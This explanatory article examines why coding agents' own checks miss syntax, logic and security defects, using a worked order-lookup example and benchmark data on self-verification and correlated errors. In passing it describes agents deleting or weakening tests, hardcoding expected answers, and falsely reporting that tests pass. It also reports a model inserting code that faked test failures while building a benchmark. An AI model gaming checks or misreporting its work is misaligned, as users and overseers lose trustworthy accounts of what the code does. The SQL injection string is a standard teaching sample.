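# Silent errors in AI self-verification: syntax, logic and security flaws that a model's own checks miss

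## What self-verification is and how an error passes through it

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. A coding agent is a software tool that lets a language model edit files and run commands on a computer. Programmers use coding agents to fix bugs, add features and build whole applications from a description in ordinary English. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two examples.

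A coding agent usually checks its work before handing it in, by compiling the code, running some tests and perhaps rereading its changes. Self-verification is any check that the system that wrote the code makes or chooses before it reports the work done. A silent error is a defect that remains in the code after those checks have passed and the agent has reported the work as finished. The person who asked for the code then has a faulty program that seems to work, along with a truthful report that the tests pass.

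### From request to report

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's Codex agent. The software around the model sends it the user's request along with standing instructions. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to list a folder or run a test. If the model asks for a tool, the software executes the command, adds the output to the text the model has received so far, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request, which ends the turn. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. To fix failing tests, for example, the agent might run the test suite, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the suite again.

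Nothing in this loop forces the model to run a check. The model picks each step, and the turn ends when it stops asking for tools. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says that, for an ordinary request, the model stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. Anthropic's *Best practices* says that without a check the agent can run, the only signal is that the work "looks done", and the user has to find every mistake.

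When a check runs, its output comes back as text, which the model has to read correctly. *Failure as a Process* (2026) traces an agent whose command to enter a project folder failed without printing anything. At step 2, the agent took the empty output for success and started building a website in the wrong place. The first visible sign of the mistake came at step 23, when a version-control command reported that the folder was not a repository.

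The loop can also work as intended. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes a run in which an agent had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs. The agent wrote a full proof and compiled it. The compiler rejected one line and printed the reason. The agent rewrote the line and compiled again, and the command ended with "exit=0". Here the compiler tests almost exactly what the user asked for, which no single check comes close to doing in most programming work.

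### What a pass means, check by check

Parsing and compiling come first. A parser checks whether code follows the grammar of the language, and a compiler then translates it. If the code passes, it is well-formed and, in languages that declare the type of each value, its types fit together. Passing guarantees less in Python, where a function can refer to a name that is never defined and still parse. The error appears only when that line runs.

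A linter checks code against a list of rules without running it. A pass means that no rule matched, so its value depends on which rules are on the list. Aider (2024), an open-source coding tool, lints each file after the model edits it, and its basic linters look for syntax errors and other fatal problems. To catch more kinds of problems, users have to supply their own linter.

Tests written by the agent are harder to interpret. A test needs an input and a source for the right answer, which testers call an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the difficulty as telling a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour given only an input. In the simplest kind of test, the oracle is a number the test's author typed in. So when the agent writes the test, a pass means that the program gave the answers the agent expected on the inputs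 the agent picked. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark of software features that change in stages, points out that a check can target exactly the behaviour the user requested and still encode an incorrect result. The environment a test runs in can also be wrong. In *GameSWE* (2026), agents change the code of video games without being able to run them, so they fall back on syntax checks, text searches and mock versions of the game built on their own assumptions. A pass on a mock shows that the code works under those assumptions, which may not match the real game.

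Most projects already contain tests written by earlier developers. If these pass, the behaviour those developers thought to test still works. The tests usually predate the request, so they may not cover the new feature. The agent also decides which tests to run and can often edit them.

Re-reading is the check that needs no tools. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) gives a prompt for it.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* prompts the agent, after it submits a fix, to act as a hostile reviewer, assume the fix is wrong, and work out the correct result from the bug report before looking again at the code's output. A pass means that the model wrote down no objection it thought worth acting on. Some tools give this job to a second copy of the model that has not seen the first copy's reasoning, but this is still self-verification because the same model does the checking.

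The last check is hardly a check at all. Every command that finishes on a computer leaves behind a number, its exit code, and many tools let work through if the number is 0. Aider's *Linting and testing* describes such a gate: the tool tries to repair the code if the test command returns anything other than zero. By the convention in GNU's *3.7.5 Exit Status*, part of the manual for the Bash command line, zero counts as success "for the shell's purposes". What it says about the code depends on the command:

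- From pytest, a common test runner for Python, zero means that it collected tests and all of them passed. pytest's *Exit codes* reserves a different number, 5, for a run that found no tests.
- From a plain Python script, zero means only that the script reached its end without an uncaught error. A file that defines ten test functions and never calls them exits with 0.
- From a chain of commands, zero may describe the wrong command. An agent might run `pytest | tail -5` to see only the last five lines of output. As GNU's *3.2.3 Pipelines* explains, the chain returns the code of its last command unless the user has switched on an option named `pipefail`. The tests can fail, `tail` can print the failure without trouble, and the gate receives a 0.

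Claude Code lets users install a script that blocks the agent from finishing until a check passes, but according to Anthropic, the tool overrides the script after eight blocks in a row, so the agent can finish without passing the check.

### Checks from outside

An external check is a test, scan or review that the code's author did not write and cannot change. A security scan that a company runs on every code change is external if the agent cannot alter its rules, even if the agent knows them. A project's existing tests are external only while the agent cannot change them.

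Hidden tests are external tests that the agent never sees, and researchers use them to decide whether its work is correct. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) formalizes the idea with two test suites derived from the same specification, one visible to the agent and one withheld. Each suite is a finite set of pairs, each with an input and an oracle. Far more programs pass the visible suite than satisfy the specification, because the suite samples only a small part of the possible inputs. The hidden suite is meant to catch some of the programs that pass the visible suite but violate the specification. It is also a finite sample, so code that passes it can still be wrong.

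### Three kinds of defect

Syntax and structural errors are faults in how the code is put together, such as malformed statements, undefined names, or a web page that loads a renamed file by its old name. Many of them stop the program as soon as it reaches them, so they are easy to find if that code is run.

A program with a logic error can run successfully and give plausible output while carrying out the wrong computation (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*). The paper is about engineering simulation, where few people could spot a wrong stress value by eye.

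Code with a security flaw does what the user asked and also what an attacker wants. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent assigned to repair code that built a system command from external input. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless input.

### An order lookup with three defects

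Suppose a shop asks a coding agent for a function that returns what a customer owes for an order. The specification says that orders from 100 upwards get 10% off, and that old orders sit in a separate archive table. The agent writes this:

```python
def amount_due(db, customer, ref, archived=False):
    """Return what a customer owes for one order,
    or None if the customer has no such order."""
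    if archived:
        sql = "SELECT total, FROM old_orders"
    else:
        sql = "SELECT total FROM orders"

    sql += " WHERE customer = '" + customer + "'"
    sql += " AND ref = '" + ref + "'"

    row = db.execute(sql).fetchone()
    if row is None:
        return None

    total = row[0]
    if total > 100:
        total = total * 0.9
    return total
```

The text in quotation marks is SQL, the language in which programs put questions to a database. The agent then sets up a small database and writes two tests, for an order of 50 and an order of 150:

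```python
import sqlite3
from orders import amount_due

db = sqlite3.connect(":memory:")
db.execute("CREATE TABLE orders (customer, ref, total)")
db.execute("CREATE TABLE old_orders (customer, ref, total)")
db.execute("INSERT INTO orders VALUES ('ann', 'A1', 50)")
db.execute("INSERT INTO orders VALUES ('ann', 'A2', 150)")

def test_small_order():
    assert amount_due(db, "ann", "A1") == 50

def test_large_order():
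    assert amount_due(db, "ann", "A2") == 135
```

Both pass. The file parses, every name in it exists, and pytest exits with 0. The agent reports that it has added the function with the discount and that all tests pass, which is true. Now someone who has read the specification, and has not read the agent's tests, adds three more:

```python
db.execute("INSERT INTO orders VALUES ('ann', 'A3', 100)")
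db.execute("INSERT INTO old_orders VALUES ('ann', 'Z1', 80)")

def test_archived_order():
    assert amount_due(db, "ann", "Z1", archived=True) == 80

def test_order_of_exactly_100():
    assert amount_due(db, "ann", "A3") == 90

def test_quote_marks_in_reference():
    assert amount_due(db, "eve", "' OR '1'='1") is None
```

All three fail. The archive test crashes with a syntax error because the archive query has a stray comma after `total`. Python's parser accepted the comma because it treats the whole query as text. Only the database parses the query as SQL, and only when the line runs. Neither of the agent's tests requested an archived order.

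An order of exactly 100 returns 100 instead of 90 because the code applies the discount only above 100, while the specification requires it starting at 100. Orders of 50 and 150 give the same results under either rule.

In the last test Eve, who has no orders, types a fragment of SQL where the shop expects an order reference. The function joins her text straight into the query, whose condition then ends in `OR '1'='1'` and is true of every row. Eve gets the first order in the table and learns that another customer owes 50. This is SQL injection, an old and well-known attack. The usual defence is to pass the values to the database separately from the query, so that it never runs them as instructions.

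The three outside tests are difficult to write to different degrees. For the comma, any call that reaches the archive branch will do, and the expected value hardly matters. A coverage tool, which records the lines that ran, would have shown that this branch never did. It would not have helped with the discount, because the agent's two tests already exercise both sides of that condition. Finding that error takes the input 100 and the right answer for it. If the agent had thought of testing 100 while still reading "from" as "above", it would have entered 100 as the expected result, and the test would have passed. The injection test needs an input that no honest customer would type and a requirement that the shop never wrote down.

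### What a silent error is not

Researchers define "silent" differently. Bai and colleagues use the word only for security failures. They call a patch that fails to parse or fails its functional tests an explicit failure. A patch that parses and passes those tests but draws a warning from a later security check is a candidate silent failure, which a person then reviews. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, counts a "silent semantic failure" when an agent submits a patch in all five of its attempts at a task and none of the patches passes the project's tests. That definition doesn't require the agent to have checked anything. The "green, then claimed" category in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) is closer to the sense used above. It covers cases where the agent ran tests, the last run passed, and its closing messages claimed success without a hedge. If such a submission then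 fails the hidden tests, it contains a silent error. Comparing rates based on these different definitions requires care.

A silent error is also different from a lie. An agent that writes "all tests pass" after a run with a failure, or after no run, has made a false report that its own record contradicts, though the record may not show whether it meant to deceive. In the order example, the report is accurate. Anthropic advises users to have the agent show its evidence, such as the command and its output, instead of just asserting success. This protects well against false reports, but it would not have helped the shop, because the evidence was genuine.

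Tampering leaves similar traces. An agent under pressure to pass its tests can delete a failing test, weaken it, or write code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers. Sion and April distinguish this from two problems that involve no such pressure: the code and tests can share a misreading of the specification, and a builder can test too little. Comparing the test files before and after the agent's work will often reveal an edited test, but it would find nothing in the order example, where nobody edited a test.

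Finally, an agent can fail and say so, which leaves the user without working code but aware of the failure. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, includes runs where the new agent's own check rejects its output and the agent reports the failure. Mehta likewise treats a run that ends without a patch as an honest abstention.

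## How to measure a self-check, and why checks fail together with the code

In the order example, a function with three defects passed the agent's tests. How often this happens depends on both how good the check is and how often the code was wrong before the check, and measuring the two separately takes some record-keeping.

Luo and colleagues take the first complete solution that an agent produces in a run, which they call the candidate. They apply the benchmark's official evaluation to it, and they record whether the agent's own check passed it or exposed an error. There are four possible cases:

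| | Check passes | Check reports an error |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate is right | correct pass | false alarm |
| Candidate is wrong | missed error | detected error |

A missed error becomes a silent error if the agent hands the candidate in. Some checks crash or time out without giving an answer. Luo and colleagues count those separately, and the arithmetic below ignores them. They define these rates, among others:

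- The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong candidates on which the check reports an error.
- The correct-pass rate, c, is the share of right candidates that pass.
- Error-signal precision is the share of error reports that concern a wrong candidate.
- Pass reliability is the share of passing candidates that are right.
- The repair rate is the share of detected errors that the agent turns into a right final solution.

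The detection rate and the correct-pass rate describe the check, and calculating them requires knowing which candidates were right. A user sees a pass without knowing whether the candidate is right. Pass reliability measures how far the user can trust that pass.

### The same check on easy and hard work

Call the share of right candidates p. Then a fraction cp of all candidates is right and passes, and a fraction (1 − d)(1 − p) is wrong and passes anyway. So:

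pass reliability = cp / (cp + (1 − d)(1 − p))

Take c = 0.90 and d = 0.61, which are close to the averages that Luo and colleagues measured across ten agents. This is what such a check does with two batches of 1,000 candidates:

| | Hard batch (p = 0.3) | Easy batch (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Right and passed | 270 | 810 |
| Wrong and passed | 273 | 39 |
| Right, but flagged | 30 | 90 |
| Wrong and flagged | 427 | 61 |
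| Pass reliability | 50% | 95% |
| Error-signal precision | 93% | 40% |

On the hard batch, code that passes the check is right about half the time. On the easy batch, it is right 95% of the time, but 90% of the code there would be right without the check. In both batches, a pass multiplies the odds that the candidate is right by c/(1 − d), or about 2.3. This raises the odds from 3 to 7 to roughly even on the hard batch, and from 9 to 1 to about 21 to 1 on the easy batch.

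Error reports, by contrast, are nearly always genuine on the hard batch but mostly false alarms on the easy batch, so an agent that acts on every report there will mostly edit code that was already right.

Pass reliability therefore transfers poorly from one study to another. In Luo and colleagues' data, the small model Qwen3.5-9B detected 70% of its errors, while Opus 4.8 detected 58%. Yet only 30% of the candidates Qwen passed were correct, compared with 67% for Opus, because so few of Qwen's candidates were correct in the first place.

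If the agent repairs half the errors it detects and never breaks a correct candidate, it ends the hard batch with about 514 correct solutions out of 1,000. Of the rest, 273 are errors the check missed and about 213 are errors the check caught but the agent failed to fix. Some of those 213 will also become silent errors if the agent rechecks its faulty repair and the check passes.

### Adding more checks

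Repeated checks can catch errors that a single check misses. If one check misses 39% of wrong candidates and three such checks are independent, about 6% of wrong candidates (0.39 × 0.39 × 0.39) get past all three. Independence is a strong condition because it requires that a miss by one check make a miss by the next no more likely.

Suppose 20 out of every 100 wrong candidates rest on an error that all three checks share, such as a misreading of the specification. Each check still misses 39 of the 100. All three miss the same 20, and each misses a further 19 of the remaining 80, or about 24%. The chance that all three miss any given one of those 80 is about 1.3%, which adds about one more candidate. The three checks together therefore miss about 21%, where the independent ones missed 6%. More checks would bring the figure closer to 20% but never below it. If the checks shared every error,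 three would miss the same 39% as one. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a code writer and a code reviewer from one model family come close to this when no outside specification exists to compare the code with.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives the resulting ceiling on pass reliability. If m is the share of errors that no check in the chain catches, and correct candidates always pass, the ceiling is p / (p + (1 − p)m). With m = 0.2, the ceiling is 68% on the hard batch and 98% on the easy one, however many checks the agent runs. In practice, correct candidates don't always pass. Three checks that each pass 90% of correct code, with independent false alarms, would let only 73% of it through.

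Tests within a single suite also tend to miss the same errors. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats n tests with average correlation r as equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent tests, a number that can never exceed 1/r. If each test has a 20% chance of exposing a given wrong program and r is 0.1, even an unlimited number of tests is equivalent to only ten independent ones, and the detection rate levels off at about 89%. The formula is an approximation, but in the paper's experiments with randomly generated inputs, the detection rate did level off below 100%.

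### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions against each other by running both on many inputs and accepting the output wherever they agreed. An agent that writes a function and then the expected answers is doing something similar, except that it wrote both versions itself.

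All of this assumes that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, write the same program in Pascal. It read simulated radar data, evaluated fifteen geometric and other conditions, and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each received fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs, and each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set of tests, because a common set could have filtered out the faults they shared.

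Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

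About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program, and these shared faults appeared at both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically valid but gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

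Knight and Leveson suggested that different people make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They did not blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. They also suggested that compilers and ordinary testing tend to remove one-off slips but leave shared misconceptions. If so, the defects that survive a first check are the ones a second check is most likely to miss.

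The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson said that N-version programming might still be useful. Some supporters of the method attacked the work anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to Shape of Code, later studies replicated the result, though the share of common faults varied.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

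Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to coding agents. They combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-case entry test. Of these, 27 never failed on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with the 115 inputs expected if the programs had failed independently.

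One mistake accounts for much of this. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are almost in a line, the first circle is far larger than the second. The mistake appeared in different agents and different languages.

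Ron and colleagues still recommend using several versions, because majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One bad program makes this improvement look somewhat larger than it is. It failed 10,469 times, and without it the other 47 average about 173. Voting is very good at overruling one bad program, but it did not correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs shared it, and the worst trios still failed 419 times.

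### Do different models make different mistakes?

A second model used as the checker may make the same mistakes as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

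Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and the test used multiple-choice questions rather than programs. But the reason two models agree on a wrong answer hardly matters when one is checking the other. Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers by comparing them with their own. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

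Ma and colleagues compared faulty programs from contest problems and found that language models' errors cluster more tightly than human errors. Test suites built mainly from model-generated data missed human bugs much more often than model bugs. Models also seem especially likely to accept their own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judging wrong answers to questions about medical images were more likely to accept their own, even though they weren't told which model had produced each answer.

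*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that switching to a different model family lowered the correlation between two overseers' errors but did not shrink their blind spot.

Asking more judges can help, depending on the task. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems. A third of those answers were each accepted by at least six of the judges. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one did not help, as it raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53% and of right answers from 93% to 96%. On graduate-level science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and improved the final results by up to 4.8 percentage points. Iyengar also found that a forecast from the judges' average accuracy overstated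 this gain about twofold, because their accuracy varied with question difficulty. The base-rate formula has the same weakness if its inputs are averages from a very mixed set of tasks.

### Sampling until something passes

A developer can also have the model write many solutions and keep one that passes. If the developer picks at random among the passing samples, Iyengar gives the exact chance of ending up with a correct one after N samples as (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N), where s is the chance that a sample passes and a is the chance that it passes and is correct. The ratio a/s is the pass reliability. With the check used above and p = 0.3, the chance of ending up with a correct solution is 27% with one sample, 39% with two and 49% with five. More samples barely raise it, because it cannot exceed a/s, which is 50% here.

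In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models resample solutions to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, until one passed the standard tests. They then graded that solution with a much larger test suite. The share of passing solutions that failed the larger suite rose with the number of attempts. Easy problems pass early, so later attempts go to hard problems, where a passing solution is more likely to be wrong.

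They also penalized false passes. When the penalty was four times the reward for a correct solution, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with free compute. In general, submitting a passing solution has a positive expected value only if pass reliability exceeds k/(k + 1), where k is the ratio of penalty to reward. For k = 4, the threshold is 80%.

Stroebl and colleagues found that solutions that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Iyengar, using data from the same study, found that wrong solutions passed more often when they came from stronger models: 1.5% of wrong solutions passed for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings are true because the first is a share of passing solutions and the second is a share of wrong ones. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the same tests catch a smaller share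 of them. These are old models, and the trend suggests that a test suite needs to be measured again whenever the model changes.

Later work has refined the ceiling without removing it. In *ROC-N-Reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved that, with unlimited computing, resampling until a solution passes reaches the same accuracy as picking the best-scoring of N solutions. They also showed that results with few samples generally cannot predict this limit. Setlur and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *VerifiAgent* (2025), argue that methods with a verifier scale more robustly than methods without one. This is compatible with a ceiling, since an imperfect check can still be better than none. If a check produces a score, the developer can also raise the threshold for passing, which is not possible with a pass-or-fail test.

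### When checking is easier than producing

However, checking an answer is often far easier than finding it, as in sudoku. If a check catches every wrong candidate, then d = 1 and pass reliability is 100%, no matter how bad the model is. A proof checker comes close to this for a fixed mathematical statement. Stroebl and colleagues point out that false alarms do little harm in that setting, because the model can try again. Even a weak model can then find a right answer, given enough attempts.

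The objection holds when an independent oracle exists and is easy to run. For example, if an agent has to rewrite an old program in a new language without changing its behaviour, the old program supplies the right output for any input, and that output doesn't depend on how the agent read the request. The discount in the order example has no such oracle, because the right price depends on how someone reads the word "from".

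The source of the right answer can be external to the system under test without being independent of it. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, judges independence by whether the source could fail for the same reasons as the system. By that standard, a second language model's answer is external but not independent, while a physical measurement or a symbolic calculation is independent.

The oracle has to be able to check many inputs with little effort because many defects are rare. One of the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on 323 inputs in a million, so it had a 94% chance of passing 200 random tests. They found its faults because their reference program could produce expected results for a million inputs. A human expert working by hand might manage a few dozen.

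Even a good oracle may check only part of what makes an answer correct. Yin gives the example of checking an equation's solutions by substituting them back in, which confirms each proposed solution but cannot reveal a missing one. Likewise, if a shop's search function returns three orders that match the query but omits a fourth, checking those three will not reveal the omission.

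## Agents' own checks compared with hidden tests

To measure how often a passing self-check is wrong, researchers need hidden tests and a record of what the agent checked. Two experiments from autumn 2026 have both. Luo and colleagues graded about 2,500 first candidates on single tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by Alejandro Cuadron and Arpit Gupta of Amazon, followed agents through twenty requests in a row and ran hidden tests after each one.

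### Grading the first complete solution

Luo and colleagues used version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands into a terminal. Each task has its own environment, a solution written by a person, and tests that determine whether the agent succeeded (*Terminal-Bench*, 2026). Version 2.1 fixes defects that an audit, *Benchmarks as Software*, found in 28 of the previous version's 89 tasks. In one of these tasks, the instructions specified a PostgreSQL query, but the tests checked for output from Spark SQL, a different database system (Terminal-Bench announcement, 2026).

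Ten models attempted every task three times. All ran inside Terminus-2, a simple program that gives the model one terminal and prompts it at each turn for an analysis, a plan and a list of commands. Its instructions do not tell the model to test its work.

Three language models then judged the transcripts without seeing the benchmark's results. Each marked the command after which the agent first had a complete solution that it could have handed in. A complete program that gave wrong answers counted, even if the agent soon replaced it, but a plan or half-finished file did not. The judges also labelled the first round of checks on this solution, and the majority label was used. That round ended when the agent started to repair something.

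Next, Luo and colleagues started a fresh copy of the task's environment, replayed the agent's commands up to the marked one, and ran the benchmark's tests on the result. This worked for 98% of the candidates they tried.

The labelling rules are lenient in one respect. A round of checks counts as detecting an error if its output contradicts the task, even if the agent overlooks the contradiction. Any check counts, however narrow, but merely writing that the solution looks correct does not. For example, if an agent lists a folder to confirm that a file exists, the check passes if the file is there.

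The agents checked their candidates in 99.53% of cases, so they hardly ever skipped this step. The checks exposed an error in 61.43% of the wrong candidates. When a check reported an error, the candidate really was wrong 92.65% of the time. But only 51.52% of the candidates that passed were right, and the agents repaired only 49.36% of the errors that their checks had exposed. These are averages over ten models that differ widely:

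| Model | First candidate right | Errors detected | Detected errors repaired | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20% | 72% | 25% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 33% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 25% | 63% | 36% | 48% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25% | 71% | 31% | 45% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 55% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 68% | 77% |
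| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 76% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 79% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 78% |

The stronger models detected a smaller share of their errors but repaired far more of the ones they detected. One likely reason for the lower detection rate is that a weak model's mistakes are often crude, such as a crash that almost any check exposes, while the mistakes in a strong model's first attempt are harder to see.

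Checking raised the average share of correct solutions from 31.9% for first candidates to 57.3% for final solutions, a gain of 25.4 percentage points. Every model improved, by between 14.6 and 36.5 points. These figures may slightly overstate the benefit of checking, because agents might have written their first versions more carefully if they had known they couldn't revise them.

An agent may still correct an error that its first round of checks missed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first candidates were wrong in 59% of runs. The first checks exposed about half of these errors and the agent repaired about two thirds of those, which accounts for a gain of roughly 20 points in its success rate. But the rate rose by 37 points. Unless the judges mislabelled many runs, most of the other 17 points must come from errors that the first checks missed and the agent corrected later.

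Luo and colleagues also report that models with a higher repair rate solved more tasks overall, with a correlation of 0.98. This correlation is less informative than it looks because repaired solutions count towards the final score, and a model that programs better will do better on both measures.

The judges are a weak point. On 20 transcripts with human-corrected labels, the three judges got 77% to 87% of the labels right. In 74% of the transcripts, all three agreed on where the first candidate appeared. A judge that marks this point too early counts unfinished work as a wrong candidate.

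The results also come from a single agent program. *Benchmarks as Software* found that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus-2 lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points, and that a larger budget per task closed the gap. Finally, the models are a generation old. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard lists GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 87.4%, well above any model in the experiment.

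### Training a model to check its work

Luo and colleagues tried to train three smaller models to check their own work better. The usual method trains a small model to imitate complete runs by a stronger one, so the small model learns to check the stronger model's work, which contains different mistakes from its own.

In Luo and colleagues' alternative, Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation, the small model writes the first candidate. The stronger GLM-5.2 then follows detailed instructions to check the candidate, repair it if necessary and check it again. Under these instructions, it may not take a test's expected result from the code being tested. Luo and colleagues kept only the runs that ended in a correct solution, removed the instructions from the record, and trained the small model only on GLM-5.2's part.

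The share of Terminal-Bench tasks solved in a single attempt rose from 27% to 36% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 46% to 63% for Qwen3.5-27B, and from 38% to 50% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Imitating complete runs on the same tasks gave 28%, 55% and 45%, respectively.

The difference was larger on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects that was not used in training. Imitating complete runs lowered scores there by 6 to 26 points, while the new method changed them by −2 to +4 points.

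Better checking explains only part of the improvement, because the trained models' first candidates were also right more often, by 5.5 percentage points on average. The gain from later work grew by 7.2 points.

### Twenty requests in a row

Single-task experiments cannot show what happens to an error after the agent submits its code. Cuadron and Gupta therefore built BOBA-Bench from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects, most of them small. They created a request from each change in which the developers had edited both code and tests, and the new tests failed on the old code but passed on the new code. The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. For a typical request, the developers themselves changed 73 lines.

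Language models wrote the specification for each request using the developers' tests, commit messages and bug reports, but not their code. Models from three companies then had to agree that the specification contained everything a competent engineer would need to pass the tests. Humans have not yet systematically reviewed the specifications.

The agent receives the first specification, edits the project, tests it however it likes, and submits. A separate copy of the system then runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones. Whether or not the code passes, the next request starts a new conversation with the code as the agent left it. The agent never learns the hidden test results or that the requests form a chain. Ten models worked through all 280 chains eight times.

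During construction, Cuadron and Gupta used GPT-5.6 to repair broken software environments, and they accepted a repair if the developers' code then passed the right tests. Some repaired environments contained code that changed a passing test result into a failing one, which faked the failure required before the developers' change. The acceptance check had run inside the environment it was checking. They dropped 32 suspicious environments and rebuilt the grading system, moving the grader into a separate container.

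A submission that fails its own request's hidden tests is a miss, whether or not the agent had checked it.

### From 95% of requests to 51% of chains

On average, agents completed about 95% of requests when they started from code known to be correct. This was either the developers' code or the agent's own earlier work, retried until it passed the hidden tests. The average excludes 40 to 64 of the 140 projects, depending on the model, because the agent never produced a suitable starting point for them. It therefore covers only projects that the model could handle fairly well.

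Within chains, the share of completed requests falls to between 66% and 84%, depending on the model. Much of this fall occurs because BOBA-Bench counts a request as complete only if its own tests pass and no repairable test from an earlier request is still failing. An unrepaired error at request 5 therefore makes requests 6 to 20 incomplete as well. In the models' first attempts, 8.6% of requests introduced a new failure, and another 18.3% introduced none but left an old one unrepaired.

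At the end of the chain, the project passes every hidden test in 51% of attempts on average. The figure ranges from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5.

A small error rate is enough to produce results like these. While a chain is still free of failures, the next request introduces one about 3% to 6% of the time, depending on the model. At a constant rate of 4.5%, a typical value, the chance of completing twenty requests without a failure is 0.955 to the 20th power, or about 0.40. BOBA-Bench's strict completion rate, which requires every request to pass when the agent submits it and nothing to break afterwards, averages just under 40%. The same calculation with each model's own error rate overestimates its strict rate on first attempts by only 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points.

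The looser figure of 51% is higher because agents sometimes repair old errors while working on something else. Of the 2,800 first attempts, 1,697 broke at some point, and 360 of those passed every test at the end.

Twenty unrelated requests, each with a 95.5% chance of success, would all succeed only 40% of the time, so the fall from 95% to 51% does not by itself show that hidden errors damage later work. The evidence for damage comes from a separate comparison of earlier runs, in which the agent kept a single conversation for the whole chain. After a miss that nobody pointed out, the next request failed 22% to 30% of the time across the five models tested.

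Requests that follow a miss tend to be harder, so Cuadron and Gupta had three of the models attempt the same requests on the developers' correct code:

| Model | Next request fails after a miss | Same request fails on correct code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The difference for Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the faulty code clearly made the next request harder for the other two models.

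*FeatureArc* reports a similar pattern in four programming languages, with much larger changes. Agents passed a stage's new tests 70.2% of the time after a successful stage and 22.6% of the time after a failed one. Some of this gap must come from features that are hard at every stage. But in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error, even though it was in the same conversation and could still see its earlier work.

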